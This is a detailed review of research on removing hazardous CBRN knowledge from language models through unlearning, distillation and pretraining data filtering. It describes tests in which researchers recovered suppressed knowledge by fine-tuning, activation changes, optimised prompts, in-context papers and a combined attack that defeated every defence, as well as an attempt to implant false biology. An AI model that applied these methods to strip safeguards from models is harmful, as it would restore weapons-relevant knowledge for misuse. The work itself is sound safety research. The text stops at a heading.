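Some of those attacks used biology papers from the forget set, so part of the gain could have been new learning. Łucki's team had already tried to rule this out by fine-tuning models on the same kind of harmless examples that had undone refusal training. Ten examples raised the WMDP-Bio score of a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with RMU from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the original 64.4%. A thousand restored all of the lost accuracy, whether the developer had used RMU, refusal training or a more general unlearning method called negative preference optimisation (NPO).

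They also raised RMU's score to 64.7% without changing the weights, by adjusting the activations while the model ran, which could not have taught the model biology. With a modified search, they found prompts that raised the score to 53.9%, where the search by Li and colleagues had produced gibberish. RMU did better than refusal training in one respect, since reading answers off the model's intermediate layers recovered 31.8% with RMU and 48.2% with refusal training. Overall, though, Łucki and colleagues found that unlearning offered little beyond ordinary safety training.

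Deeb and Roger designed a test to separate knowledge a model had kept through unlearning from knowledge it gained in retraining. They collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining couldn't teach the model the held-out facts, so any correct answers beyond lucky guesses had to come from knowledge that survived the unlearning.

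They measured the recovery rate, which is the retrained model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% with RMU and two other methods, including on a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. This figure slightly overstates the attacker's success because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. After correcting for guesses, the retrained model would know about 79% as many of the facts as the original, which is still most of them.

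The test gives a low score when a model has no hidden knowledge to recover. A model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays reached only 31.2% on them after retraining. When Deeb and Roger taught a model those birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them, recovery stayed below 35% for two of the three methods. Facts added by fine-tuning seem to be easier to erase than facts from pretraining, so studies that test unlearning on invented material may make it look more effective than it is. For facts from pretraining, stronger unlearning didn't help much. Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical dates so strongly that accuracy on the material the model should have kept fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered the dates.

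The weights still encode suppressed knowledge, and something else in the weights keeps it out of the answer. An attacker only has to disable that obstacle, which takes little data and no understanding of biology. If the knowledge is absent, the attacker has to find hazardous documents, judge which are reliable and train the model on enough of them. Deeb and Roger also define absence exactly, using questions that nobody could answer by inference, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has fully removed the answer if the final weights would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the true answer been the other year. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero.

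No experiment can quite establish that knowledge has been removed rather than suppressed. For instance, a method might hide each fact in a different way, so that reviving some facts wouldn't bring back the rest. Safety doesn't always require removal, though. Li and colleagues had in mind served models, where users can't change the weights and well-suppressed knowledge may be hard enough to reach. For open-weight models, whose weights users can change, the difference between removal and suppression is most of what matters.

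### Newer unlearning methods

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences over the past several years, according to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing models against retraining and other modification. The results from 2026 are better than those from 2024, but they don't yet change the conclusion.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports attacks on several well-known unlearning methods. The attackers fine-tuned the models on part of WMDP-Bio and tested them on a held-out portion. Some methods slowed relearning, but only when each training step made a small change to the weights, and no method prevented relearning once the attackers had tried enough step sizes. This is a harsher test than Łucki's because the attack supplies relevant biology, from which even a model with no hidden knowledge would learn something.

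One diagnosis, from the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), is that after unlearning with NPO, a small change to the weights in almost any harmful direction is enough to reverse the effect. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a proposed remedy, looks for the worst small change to the weights at each step and trains the model to withstand it. It seems unreliable, as *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that its benefits were inconsistent and often came with a loss of general ability. A new technique in the same study, which acts on the weaker components of a model's internal representations, did better. Added to RMU and other methods, it lowered the accuracy that attackers could regain on WMDP-Bio, but did not stop relearning altogether.

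The most encouraging figures come from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026). After relearning from 60 examples in the forget set, Zephyr-7B with ordinary NPO scored 63% on WMDP-Bio, about the same as the untouched model. With the new method added, it scored 36%, or about 15% after correction for guessing. That is a large improvement, but the attack was light, using fewer than half as many examples as Che and colleagues allowed.

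Better results on the original test, WMDP, are less informative. A method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) lowers WMDP scores below RMU's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-34B, with slightly better MMLU scores. But models treated with RMU already scored close to guessing in 2024, while retaining nearly all the knowledge.

### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues gave the best reply to these failures, which was to accept that the old weights are the problem. They first trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone. The oracle's behaviour showed what perfect unlearning of the Korean would look like.

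They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. By behaviour alone, this was ideal unlearning. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language far faster than the oracle learned it. A model with random starting weights, given the same imitation training, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Both imitators had been trained to match the same outputs, so the difference had to come from what the bilingual model's old weights still contained.

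Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle, which a real developer wouldn't have, with a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning. A fresh model trained on its outputs mostly didn't learn the abilities that unlearning had suppressed, and sometimes resisted relearning them nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The protection depends on how well the first model was unlearned, however. In a similar experiment with arithmetic, RMU separated multiplication and division poorly from addition and subtraction, and distillation from the RMU model gave weaker protection.

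Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also developed a compromise called UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The developer unlearns the model, damages a copy of it with random noise and repairs the copy by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *α* × *β* × noise

At *α* = 0 the copy is undamaged, and as *α* approaches 1 little of the old model survives. (This *α* is unrelated to the one in RMU.) The parameter *β* sets the strength of the noise. More damage makes the hidden knowledge harder to revive, but the repair takes longer. On the language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO at its strongest matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted.

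The evidence is thinner for hazardous biology. Lee's team applied a mild version, with *α* at 0.25, to Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B. It slowed relearning on WMDP-Bio in every configuration they tried, but it also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average, and some rival methods offered about as good a trade-off. They blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining. That is plausible, but they didn't test a longer repair.

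If the ratios from the small experiments held for a leading model, full-strength UNDO would take well over half as much computation as pretraining the model again. A company that already plans to distil its model could add the unlearning step with little extra computation. Other developers would save mainly on labelling, and the remaining work would take nearly as much computation as training a new model on filtered text, which many researchers had dismissed as impractical.

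## How did Anthropic filter weapons text out of training data, and what changed?

In August 2025, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues. They removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a pretraining dataset, trained models from scratch on the remaining text, and compared them with models trained on unfiltered text. The filter they chose cut the model's advantage over guessing on a weapons-knowledge test by a third, with no significant loss on the other tests. They had turned to filtering partly because of results on unlearning by Deeb and Roger and by Łucki.

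### Choosing a classifier

A pretraining dataset is too large for people to read, so Chen and colleagues needed a program to score every document for harmfulness. They could then drop the documents that scored above some threshold. They tried several kinds of program, which differed enormously in how much compute they used.

| Method | How it scores a document | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | Applies what it learned from labelled harmful and harmless text | A model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
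| Prompted constitutional classifier | Checks the document against written rules in its prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss | Compares how well two models predict the document | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | Looks at which words and pairs of adjacent words occur | A simple word-based program, orders of magnitude cheaper than the small model |
| Named-entity matching | Measures how densely names from a list of hazards occur | Plain text search, the cheapest of all |

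The constitution is the same kind of rulebook Anthropic uses to screen conversations with Claude. Sharma and colleagues published an example for chemical weapons, which permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A prompted classifier has to apply such rules anew to each document, which takes a capable model. Fine-tuning builds the distinction between permitted and forbidden text into the weights, so a much smaller model can make it.

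Holdout loss relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts the next token as well, on average, as a random guess among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers made a "canary" model that was unusually good at predicting weapons text, either by fine-tuning it on harmful documents or by putting such documents in its prompt. If the canary predicts a new document much better than an ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the harmful material. The comparison is necessary because some texts, such as nursery rhymes, are easy for any model to predict.

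The team needed documents known to be harmful or harmless to compare these methods. It had none, so it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write them. Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. A helpful-only version of Sonnet wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP.

The team then gave each classifier except the name-matching one an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags:

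F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test contains 100 harmful documents, and a classifier flags 90 documents, of which 81 are harmful. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.81 and its F1 is about 0.85. A perfect classifier would have an F1 of 1. A classifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall but poor precision, which would lower its F1.

The prompted Sonnet classifier did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. These are good scores, but F1 depends heavily on what share of the documents is harmful. Suppose a classifier catches 94% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones. If half the documents are harmful, its F1 is 0.94. If only one in a thousand is harmful, which is probably closer to ordinary web text, the same classifier flags about 64 harmless documents for every harmful one it catches.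 Raising the threshold for flagging a document reduces these false alarms but lets more harmful text through.

Chen and colleagues also read samples of the real data their classifiers had flagged, and found the kind of CBRN material they wanted to remove. This suggests the filter was much more precise than in the example above. But reading flagged documents can't reveal how many harmful ones the filter missed.

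### Why the better classifier made a worse filter

Running Sonnet over the whole pretraining dataset would have taken too much computation. As a rough rule, running a model over a text takes a third of the computation needed to train the same model on it, so scanning a dataset with a classifier as large as the new model would add about a third to the computation needed for pretraining. The team instead used the small fine-tuned model, whose F1 score was only 0.02 lower.

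Anthropic also tried two ways of improving the small classifier's choices. One was to also flag any document that contained a name from the list of hazardous names. This made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of those documents. The other was to add the prompted Sonnet classifier as a second step. This should have been the best of the three filters, but models trained on its output did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text.

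If the second step worked as it does in Anthropic's later conversation filters, Sonnet reviewed only the documents that the small model had flagged, so it could clear those flagged by mistake but not catch any that the small model had missed. In that case, Sonnet probably cleared many of the documents whose removal would have mattered, and they went back into the training data. That would explain why the filter failed to lower weapons knowledge. The slight increase may be noise.

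Chen and colleagues suspect that Sonnet cleared the wrong documents, despite doing so well on the test, because real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Unlike an answer to a single exam question, a scientific paper may contain one hazardous passage among pages of ordinary biology. Anthropic had a similar problem with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Real conversations often fell into grey areas that the synthetic examples had not captured, and the classifier flagged some harmless discussions of current events. Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt and easier for a model to learn from labelled examples.

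The test may also have favoured Sonnet, since Sonnet had written the documents. The F1 scores were a poor guide to which filter would work, and the team discovered this only by pretraining models on the filtered data. The team chose to use the small classifier alone.

### Training models in pairs

For each comparison, the researchers pretrained two models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Otherwise, the second model would have had less to learn from and might have done worse at everything. The experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing hazardous documents with others, rather than just deleting them.

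They tested weapons knowledge with WMDP. The chemistry and biology questions in MMLU served as a check on neighbouring knowledge, meaning legitimate science close to the removed material, and they also tested the models on MMLU as a whole, mathematics, prose and computer code. For the multiple-choice tests, they expressed the filtered model's result as a share of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing:

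relative score = (filtered accuracy − guessing accuracy) / (unfiltered accuracy − guessing accuracy)

For prose and code, they used perplexity:

relative score = 2 − (filtered perplexity / unfiltered perplexity)

Both scores equal 1 when filtering changes nothing and fall below 1 when it makes the model worse. If filtering raised a model's perplexity on prose from 10 to 10.2, its score would be 0.98. A successful filter should produce a score well below 1 on WMDP and close to 1 everywhere else.

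Lowering the filter's threshold removes more hazardous text but also more legitimate science. Chemistry and biology scores fell most when the filter was too aggressive. At the threshold the team chose, 0.939, scores did not drop significantly on any of the tests of harmless knowledge. Results followed a steady pattern across thresholds except in mathematics, where filtering helped at some settings and hurt at others.

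A developer must choose a filtering threshold before pretraining and can't change it afterwards. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* later called filtering "a blunt instrument" because each training run produces a single model with fixed capabilities. A company that wanted one version for the public and another for a vetted biosecurity laboratory would have to pretrain each one separately.

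### What the 33% means

The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly, and the filtered model 30.8%. The difference is only 2.9 percentage points. But guessing alone scores about 25%, so the unfiltered model had just 8.7 points to lose. The filtered model was 5.8 points above guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Anthropic reported that filtering reduced the model's advantage over random guessing by 33%. After correction for lucky guesses, the unfiltered model scored about 11.6% and the filtered model about 7.7%, a drop of about four percentage points.

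Chen and colleagues give both accuracies as plus or minus 0.4 points but don't define this margin. If it is one standard error, the usual measure of how much a result varies by chance, and the errors in the two scores are independent, then the standard error of the difference is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57 points. The 95% range is then roughly 1.8 to 4.0 points for the drop in accuracy and 22% to 44% for the relative reduction. If the margin is already a 95% range, the relative reduction is between about 28% and 39%. In both cases the drop is too large to be noise of this kind, but the relative reduction is better described as "about a third" than as 33%.

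The true uncertainty is probably larger. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses a standard formula for the error that comes from testing a model on a limited number of questions:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of questions)

For an accuracy of 33.7% on all 3,668 public WMDP questions, the standard error is about 0.8 points, twice the margin that Chen and colleagues report. It would be larger on the biology and chemistry questions alone. Their margin therefore probably leaves out the chance variation that comes from which questions are on the test. Some of this variation cancels out when two models answer the same questions, since an unusually easy set would help both. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the standard error of the question-by-question differences between models, which would have shown whether the difference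 here was larger than chance would explain.

Training also adds random variation, because two models trained on the same data from different random starting weights won't score exactly the same. The erratic mathematics results suggest that this variation was not negligible. The team also selected the threshold from several it had compared on these tests, and a good result picked from several tends to look a little better than it would on a repeat.

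Test-taking shortcuts could bias the figure in the other direction. O'Brien and colleagues showed that a model can score above 25% on the biology questions by favouring long answers, and filtering out weapons text wouldn't prevent this. If shortcuts accounted for two points of each model's score, for instance, the advantage due to knowledge would have fallen from 6.7 points to 3.8, a reduction of 43%.

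### What the experiment could not test

The unfiltered model was poorly suited to a test of dangerous knowledge because it scored not far above guessing. Chen and colleagues describe it only as medium-sized. Zephyr-7B, a small model, scored 63.7% on the biology part of the same benchmark before unlearning. The experiment shows that filtering can remove some of the little that a weak model would have learned, but not how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise know most of the answers.

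A leading model might learn more from the few hazardous documents that escape the filter, or work out missing facts from the science the filter kept. But filtering could also become more useful as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that it became more effective with more training compute. The results from the medium-sized models can't show which effect would be stronger in a leading model.

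Even in this weak model, two thirds of the measured advantage remained after filtering. Some of it may have come from hazardous documents that the classifier missed, some from ordinary science that helps with the questions, and some from shortcuts. A better classifier would catch more of the hazardous documents, but if general biology is enough to answer a question, a developer would have to remove general biology to prevent the model from answering it.

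The researchers set out to remove text on all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but WMDP's questions cover only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so the results provide no direct evidence about radiological or nuclear knowledge. The headline figure doesn't separate biology from chemistry either, so the reduction in biological weapons knowledge could be larger or smaller than a third. Because all the questions test proxy knowledge, the score can't show whether the filtered model would be less useful to someone planning an attack.

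The researchers used WMDP to generate the harmful documents for comparing classifiers, to choose among the finished filters, and to measure the final result. This makes it more likely that the chosen filter suits WMDP in particular. A second set of weapons questions, held out until the end, would have shown whether the reduction extended to hazardous knowledge beyond WMDP.

Chen and colleagues did not test how much of the missing knowledge an attacker could recover by fine-tuning the filtered model on harmful text or by supplying such text in a prompt. They left that to future work, so their experiment does not answer the objection Li's team had raised against filtering. O'Brien and colleagues, whose study came out the same month, did retrain their filtered models.

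## How well did the filtered EleutherAI and UK AI Security Institute models resist retraining?

O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered text and then tried to restore the missing knowledge, in a study published in August 2025 and presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. After about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on papers related to biological weapons, the filtered models had learned some of the material but still scored below a model trained on unfiltered text. Fine-tuning on harmless text, which had undone earlier safeguards, restored none of the missing knowledge. But the filtered models could use hazardous text in the prompt, and an attack that combined such text with fine-tuning defeated every defence the team tried.

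### A word list and a small classifier

The pretraining data contained about 410 million web documents, so the team began with a word-list test that took very little compute. The terms came from the WMDP-Bio forget set, a collection of 24,453 scientific papers. The team used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to extract technical terms from 15,231 of these papers and discard those that, judged individually, had no bearing on biological risk. The team also compared the forget set with a collection of general biology papers, and kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances were in the forget set. The final blocklist had 6,178 terms, many of them harmless in themselves, such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

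A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. Plain text search, which needs no AI chips, cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents this way. In the full two-stage filter, the remaining documents go to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team fine-tuned to recognise hazardous papers. The filter splits long documents into pieces and rejects the whole document if any piece scores above a threshold.

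Anthropic had found that a classifier that did well on synthetic documents could still choose badly among real ones. O'Brien's team faced a similar risk, because nearly all its labelled examples were scientific papers, while the web also contains lectures, news reports and exam questions. The team therefore used a smaller Llama model to rewrite papers in those forms, and added about 75,000 real web documents that Llama 3.3 had labelled as hazardous or not.

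Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About two thirds of this was used for Llama's preparatory work, which a developer could reuse for later models.

The blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous papers in a test, but its terms came from the same collection as those papers. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure the filter's accuracy on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They read samples of what the two-stage filter had removed and found many virology and public health papers, along with some obvious mistakes, including a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

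### Strong and weak filters

The team trained the models in two phases, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a phase called annealing, on another 50 billion tokens. Half of the annealing tokens came from the web and the rest mainly from scientific papers, Wikipedia and worked questions and answers. The team could filter the data for each phase differently.

| Filter | Method in pretraining | Pretraining documents removed | Method in annealing | Annealing documents removed |
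|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Blocklist alone | 8.42% | Blocklist alone | 9.36% |
| Weak | Blocklist alone | 8.42% | Blocklist, then classifier | 4.96% |
| Extra weak | Blocklist, then classifier | 0.94% | Blocklist, then classifier | 2.02% |

The strong and weak filters differ only in the last eleventh of training. In that part, the weak filter replaced what it removed with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text roughly the same. The weak filter still rejected anything the classifier rated more than about 1% likely to be hazardous. The extra-weak filter raised this threshold to 50%.

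All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. A little of the filtered models' training text was repeated to reach that total. Each training run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the computing contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000.

The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio. It scored 52.8%, well below the 72.4% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a popular model of similar size. Filtering still had much more room to lower its score than that of Anthropic's unfiltered model, which scored only 33.7% on WMDP as a whole. None of the team's models was trained to follow instructions. According to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page describing the released models, they often repeat themselves and suit structured tests better than conversation.

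### Rebuilding the exam

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so O'Brien and colleagues relied on their two corrected versions of the exam. Three models that saw the answer options without the questions scored between 50% and 55% on the original. All three chose the right answer on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. The corrected multiple-choice version leaves out those 405 questions.

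The version that presents each answer separately is called a cloze test. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as the model's answer. They left out 197 questions that make no sense unless the options appear together, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer.

Correcting the exam lowered scores substantially. The unfiltered model answered 73% of the 405 dropped questions correctly and 43% of the remaining 868. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the original exam, 64.6% on the corrected multiple-choice version and 46.3% on the cloze version. Many earlier studies of unlearning used the original exam, so their scores probably include a good deal of this guesswork.

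But the weak filter lowered the score on the dropped questions from 73% to 57%, and the strong filter lowered it to 49%. Guessing tricks such as choosing the longest answer should still have worked after filtering, so the unfiltered model was probably also using some biology to judge which options sounded right.

The team also checked whether the filters had only removed practice with exam questions. It fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those the blocklist flagged. Both models gained about two points on the corrected multiple-choice test, so the gap between them barely changed.

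### Scores before retraining

The table gives scores from EleutherAI before any attack. Guessing would score 25% on either version of WMDP-Bio. General ability is the average score on four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Extra-weak filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
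| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |

On the cloze version, the weak filter removed about 84% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, and the strong filter removed all of it. On the multiple-choice version, the weak filter removed only half. The team describes its filtered models as close to random chance, which is true of the cloze scores but overstates the filters' effect on the multiple-choice scores.

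Some of the remaining multiple-choice performance may reflect test-taking skill. During annealing, which included many worked questions, the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score rose from 38.3% to 43.0%, while its cloze score barely moved.

The strong filter did slightly worse than the weak one on multiple choice, although it removed more. With 868 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 1.4-point difference is weak evidence of which filter is better. The team also trained only one model with each filter, so it can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs.

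The extra-weak filter removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents but eliminated about 60% of the advantage on the cloze version, so a small share of the text evidently supplies much of the measured knowledge. Llama had classified only about 11% of the flagged web documents in its sample as hazardous, which would be about 1% of the whole collection. The weak and strong filters achieved most of the remaining reduction by also removing text that Llama had classified as harmless. Either Llama mislabeled some hazardous documents as harmless, or ordinary biology text helps models answer the exam questions.

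The weakly filtered model's higher average for general ability comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's score on that test had dropped by 16 points during annealing, so the higher average isn't a real sign of improvement. On MMLU, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered one 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%. O'Brien and colleagues report no net loss outside biology, but that doesn't show how much ordinary biology knowledge the models lost through filtering.

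Another reason for caution about the size of the reduction is that the filter was unusually well suited to this exam. Its word list came from the forget set, a collection that includes the papers behind the exam questions. The filter might do less well against hazardous knowledge that the forget set doesn't cover.

### Retraining on weapons-related papers

For the main attack, the team fine-tuned its models on the entire forget set twice, a total of 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps. It attacked each model four times, twice by changing all the weights and twice by training a small set of added weights. The longest comparable attack in the team's survey of earlier work ran for 3,000 steps, and Che and colleagues had needed no more than 16. The attack was also strong because it trained the models on papers that the examiners had used to write their questions.

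Every model improved, including the unfiltered one. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little fine-tuning. The filtered models stayed below the unfiltered model throughout fine-tuning on both versions of the exam, and O'Brien and colleagues describe them as "still noticeably worse".

The team shows these results as curves and doesn't list the final scores. The main chart, for the cloze version, runs only from about 25% to 45%, and the gap before the attack was 10 to 12 points. A filtered model could therefore finish clearly below the unfiltered one and still have regained much of what filtering removed.

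The filtered models were learning during the attack, and 10,000 steps is where the experiment ended, not where their resistance gave way. The team counted a model as resistant if its score was still below the unfiltered model's. It distinguished this from robustness, which it didn't expect filtering to provide against an attacker with unlimited good data. Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, made a stronger claim in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*. He said a filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" even after further training, but the rising scores don't support that.

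The claim of a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards is better supported, since those typically failed within a few hundred steps. But the attack would still cost only about $100 if renting a chip costs $3 an hour. It took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly 0.2% of the chip time needed to pretrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more.

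They expect the main obstacle will be finding good training data. The WMDP datasets and exams were already costly to make, and a collection of truly hazardous material might take even more expertise to assemble. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how the effort put into such a collection affects what a model learns from it. The forget set consists of published papers, so part of the cost went to having experts choose them and write the questions, which an attacker might do less carefully.

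One experiment fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on a less carefully chosen collection, the 80,000 documents that the team's classifier had rated most hazardous among those removed from the annealing data. With the same amount of text, these documents raised exam scores less than the forget set did, especially on the cloze version. So an attacker who gathers papers with an automated search may get less from each one. But the forget set also contained the sources of the questions, which is an advantage for passing this exam but not for building a weapon. The team expects the difference to shrink if an attacker has everything the filter removed.

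### Retraining on harmless text

The team repeated the attack with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to the exam, to see whether it was reviving knowledge the model already had or teaching it something new. Łucki and colleagues had done much the same with other harmless text.

Circuit breaking quickly stopped working during retraining, with or without latent adversarial training, but the filtered models' scores didn't change over about 12,000 steps. This difference is the study's best evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out, while circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

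The team's other attacks had more mixed results. In one, an optimiser searched for changes to the model's activations that would make it answer a set of practice questions correctly. The same changes raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the cloze version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the search found a general trick for multiple-choice questions, since recovered knowledge should have helped on both.

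Against attacks that used only the prompt, circuit breaking did better than filtering when the prompt contained 16 solved questions, but filtering did better on average when it contained an automatically optimised string of text. Based on these results, a developer serving a closed model would have little reason to prefer filtering.

### Teaching false biology

A model with firm false beliefs might be harder to retrain than one that only lacks hazardous knowledge. Anthropic had already implanted false beliefs in a model by training it on synthetic documents. O'Brien's team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write two false versions of the forget set and mixed them into the annealing data of strongly filtered models.

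In one version, Claude changed names, numbers and technical terms so that a non-expert wouldn't notice. In the other, it replaced the content with near-nonsense based on school biology. A sample passage that the researchers gave Claude as a guide described the anthrax bacterium as a "mitochondrial virus".

The false documents slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice version. They gave no convincing advantage over filtering alone in the other tests, and often raised the models' exam scores. The higher scores surprised the team, because false biology shouldn't teach correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit patterns in the exam. Claude had also rewritten each paper separately, so the falsehoods probably didn't form a consistent account that a model could learn as fact.

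The failure doesn't rule out the idea, since a more consistent set of falsehoods might work better. But evaluating that would require a different test, because an exam that rewards familiarity with the subject can't easily distinguish a misinformed model from a knowledgeable one.

### Filtering facts and filtering behaviour

Studies of toxic text had found that filtering could backfire. Maini and colleagues had trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, some on data that included toxic and harmful text and some on data without it. O'Brien's team attacked both kinds of model and scored their answers from 0 to 1 by how fully they complied with harmful requests.

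Without an attack, filtering reduced the score from 0.16 to zero. But when the prompt contained examples of harmful answers, the filtered model scored 0.85 and the unfiltered one 0.67. After all their weights were fine-tuned on harmful answers, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.56 and 0.55.

O'Brien and colleagues think the difference depends on whether a behaviour requires specialised facts. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request doesn't, and a model can learn to do either from a few examples. A model may even need to have seen some harmful text to recognise and avoid it. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents, so a model trained without those documents lacks facts that examples of compliance can't supply.

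This explanation fits the results, but the comparison can't confirm it because the toxicity models were much smaller, had already learned to follow instructions, and were trained on data from a different filter. In practice, filtering out virology papers can't replace training the model to refuse.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

Filtering removes facts from the training data, but the model can still understand those facts when they appear in its prompt. The team tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, which Claude wrote from the abstracts of forget-set papers. The closed-book version gave the model only the question. The open-book version added the abstract containing the answer, as a search tool might if it found exactly the right paper.

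The filtered models did little better than guessing on the closed-book version. With the abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining difference comes from background knowledge that helps a reader understand the abstract. An abstract is short and the search was perfect, so the result doesn't show how well a filtered model would follow a long technical paper or combine several of them.

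Circuit breaking can help here because it disrupts the model's processing of a hazardous subject wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking added failed the open-book questions even though the answers were in the prompt. The combination also resisted solved examples in the prompt and changes to the activations better than filtering alone. Adding circuit breaking sometimes reduced general ability. With the strong filter, it lowered the average general-ability score from 55.5% to 52.6%, although adding latent adversarial training as well avoided that loss.

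An attacker with the weights can defeat the combination of filtering and circuit breaking by fine-tuning the model and then putting the missing information in the prompt. Filtering resists fine-tuning and circuit breaking resists text in the prompt, but when the team fine-tuned the models and then gave them the open-book test, every defence failed. Fine-tuning disables the circuit breaker, and the prompt supplies the facts that the filter removed, so the attacker doesn't have to teach the model all the missing biology.

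The outlook is better for closed models, where users can't remove the circuit breaker. Because a filtered model can still use the text it is given, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dual-use papers in a separate library and give the model access to them only when it is working for vetted scientists, though they didn't test this. A single filtered model could then serve both the public and a biosecurity laboratory, which would partly answer Anthropic's complaint that filtering fixes a model's abilities for everyone.

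In the original study, the team played down the danger of search tools, arguing that a person who could find hazardous papers with a model's help could also find them without it. O'Brien (2026) no longer finds this reassuring. The argument suited the chatbots of 2025, but models now carry out long tasks by themselves, so they may help someone who already has the papers to act on them. O'Brien already knows how to code, for example, but still gets a great deal of help from Claude in running experiments.

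O'Brien now worries that the study "painted a too rosy picture" of filtering and should have emphasized its failures more. O'Brien thinks an open-weight model would have to be unable to learn the hazardous knowledge or to reason about it in a prompt, and that this will take new science, not just wider use of existing methods.

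## What did OpenAI do before releasing gpt-oss with open weights?

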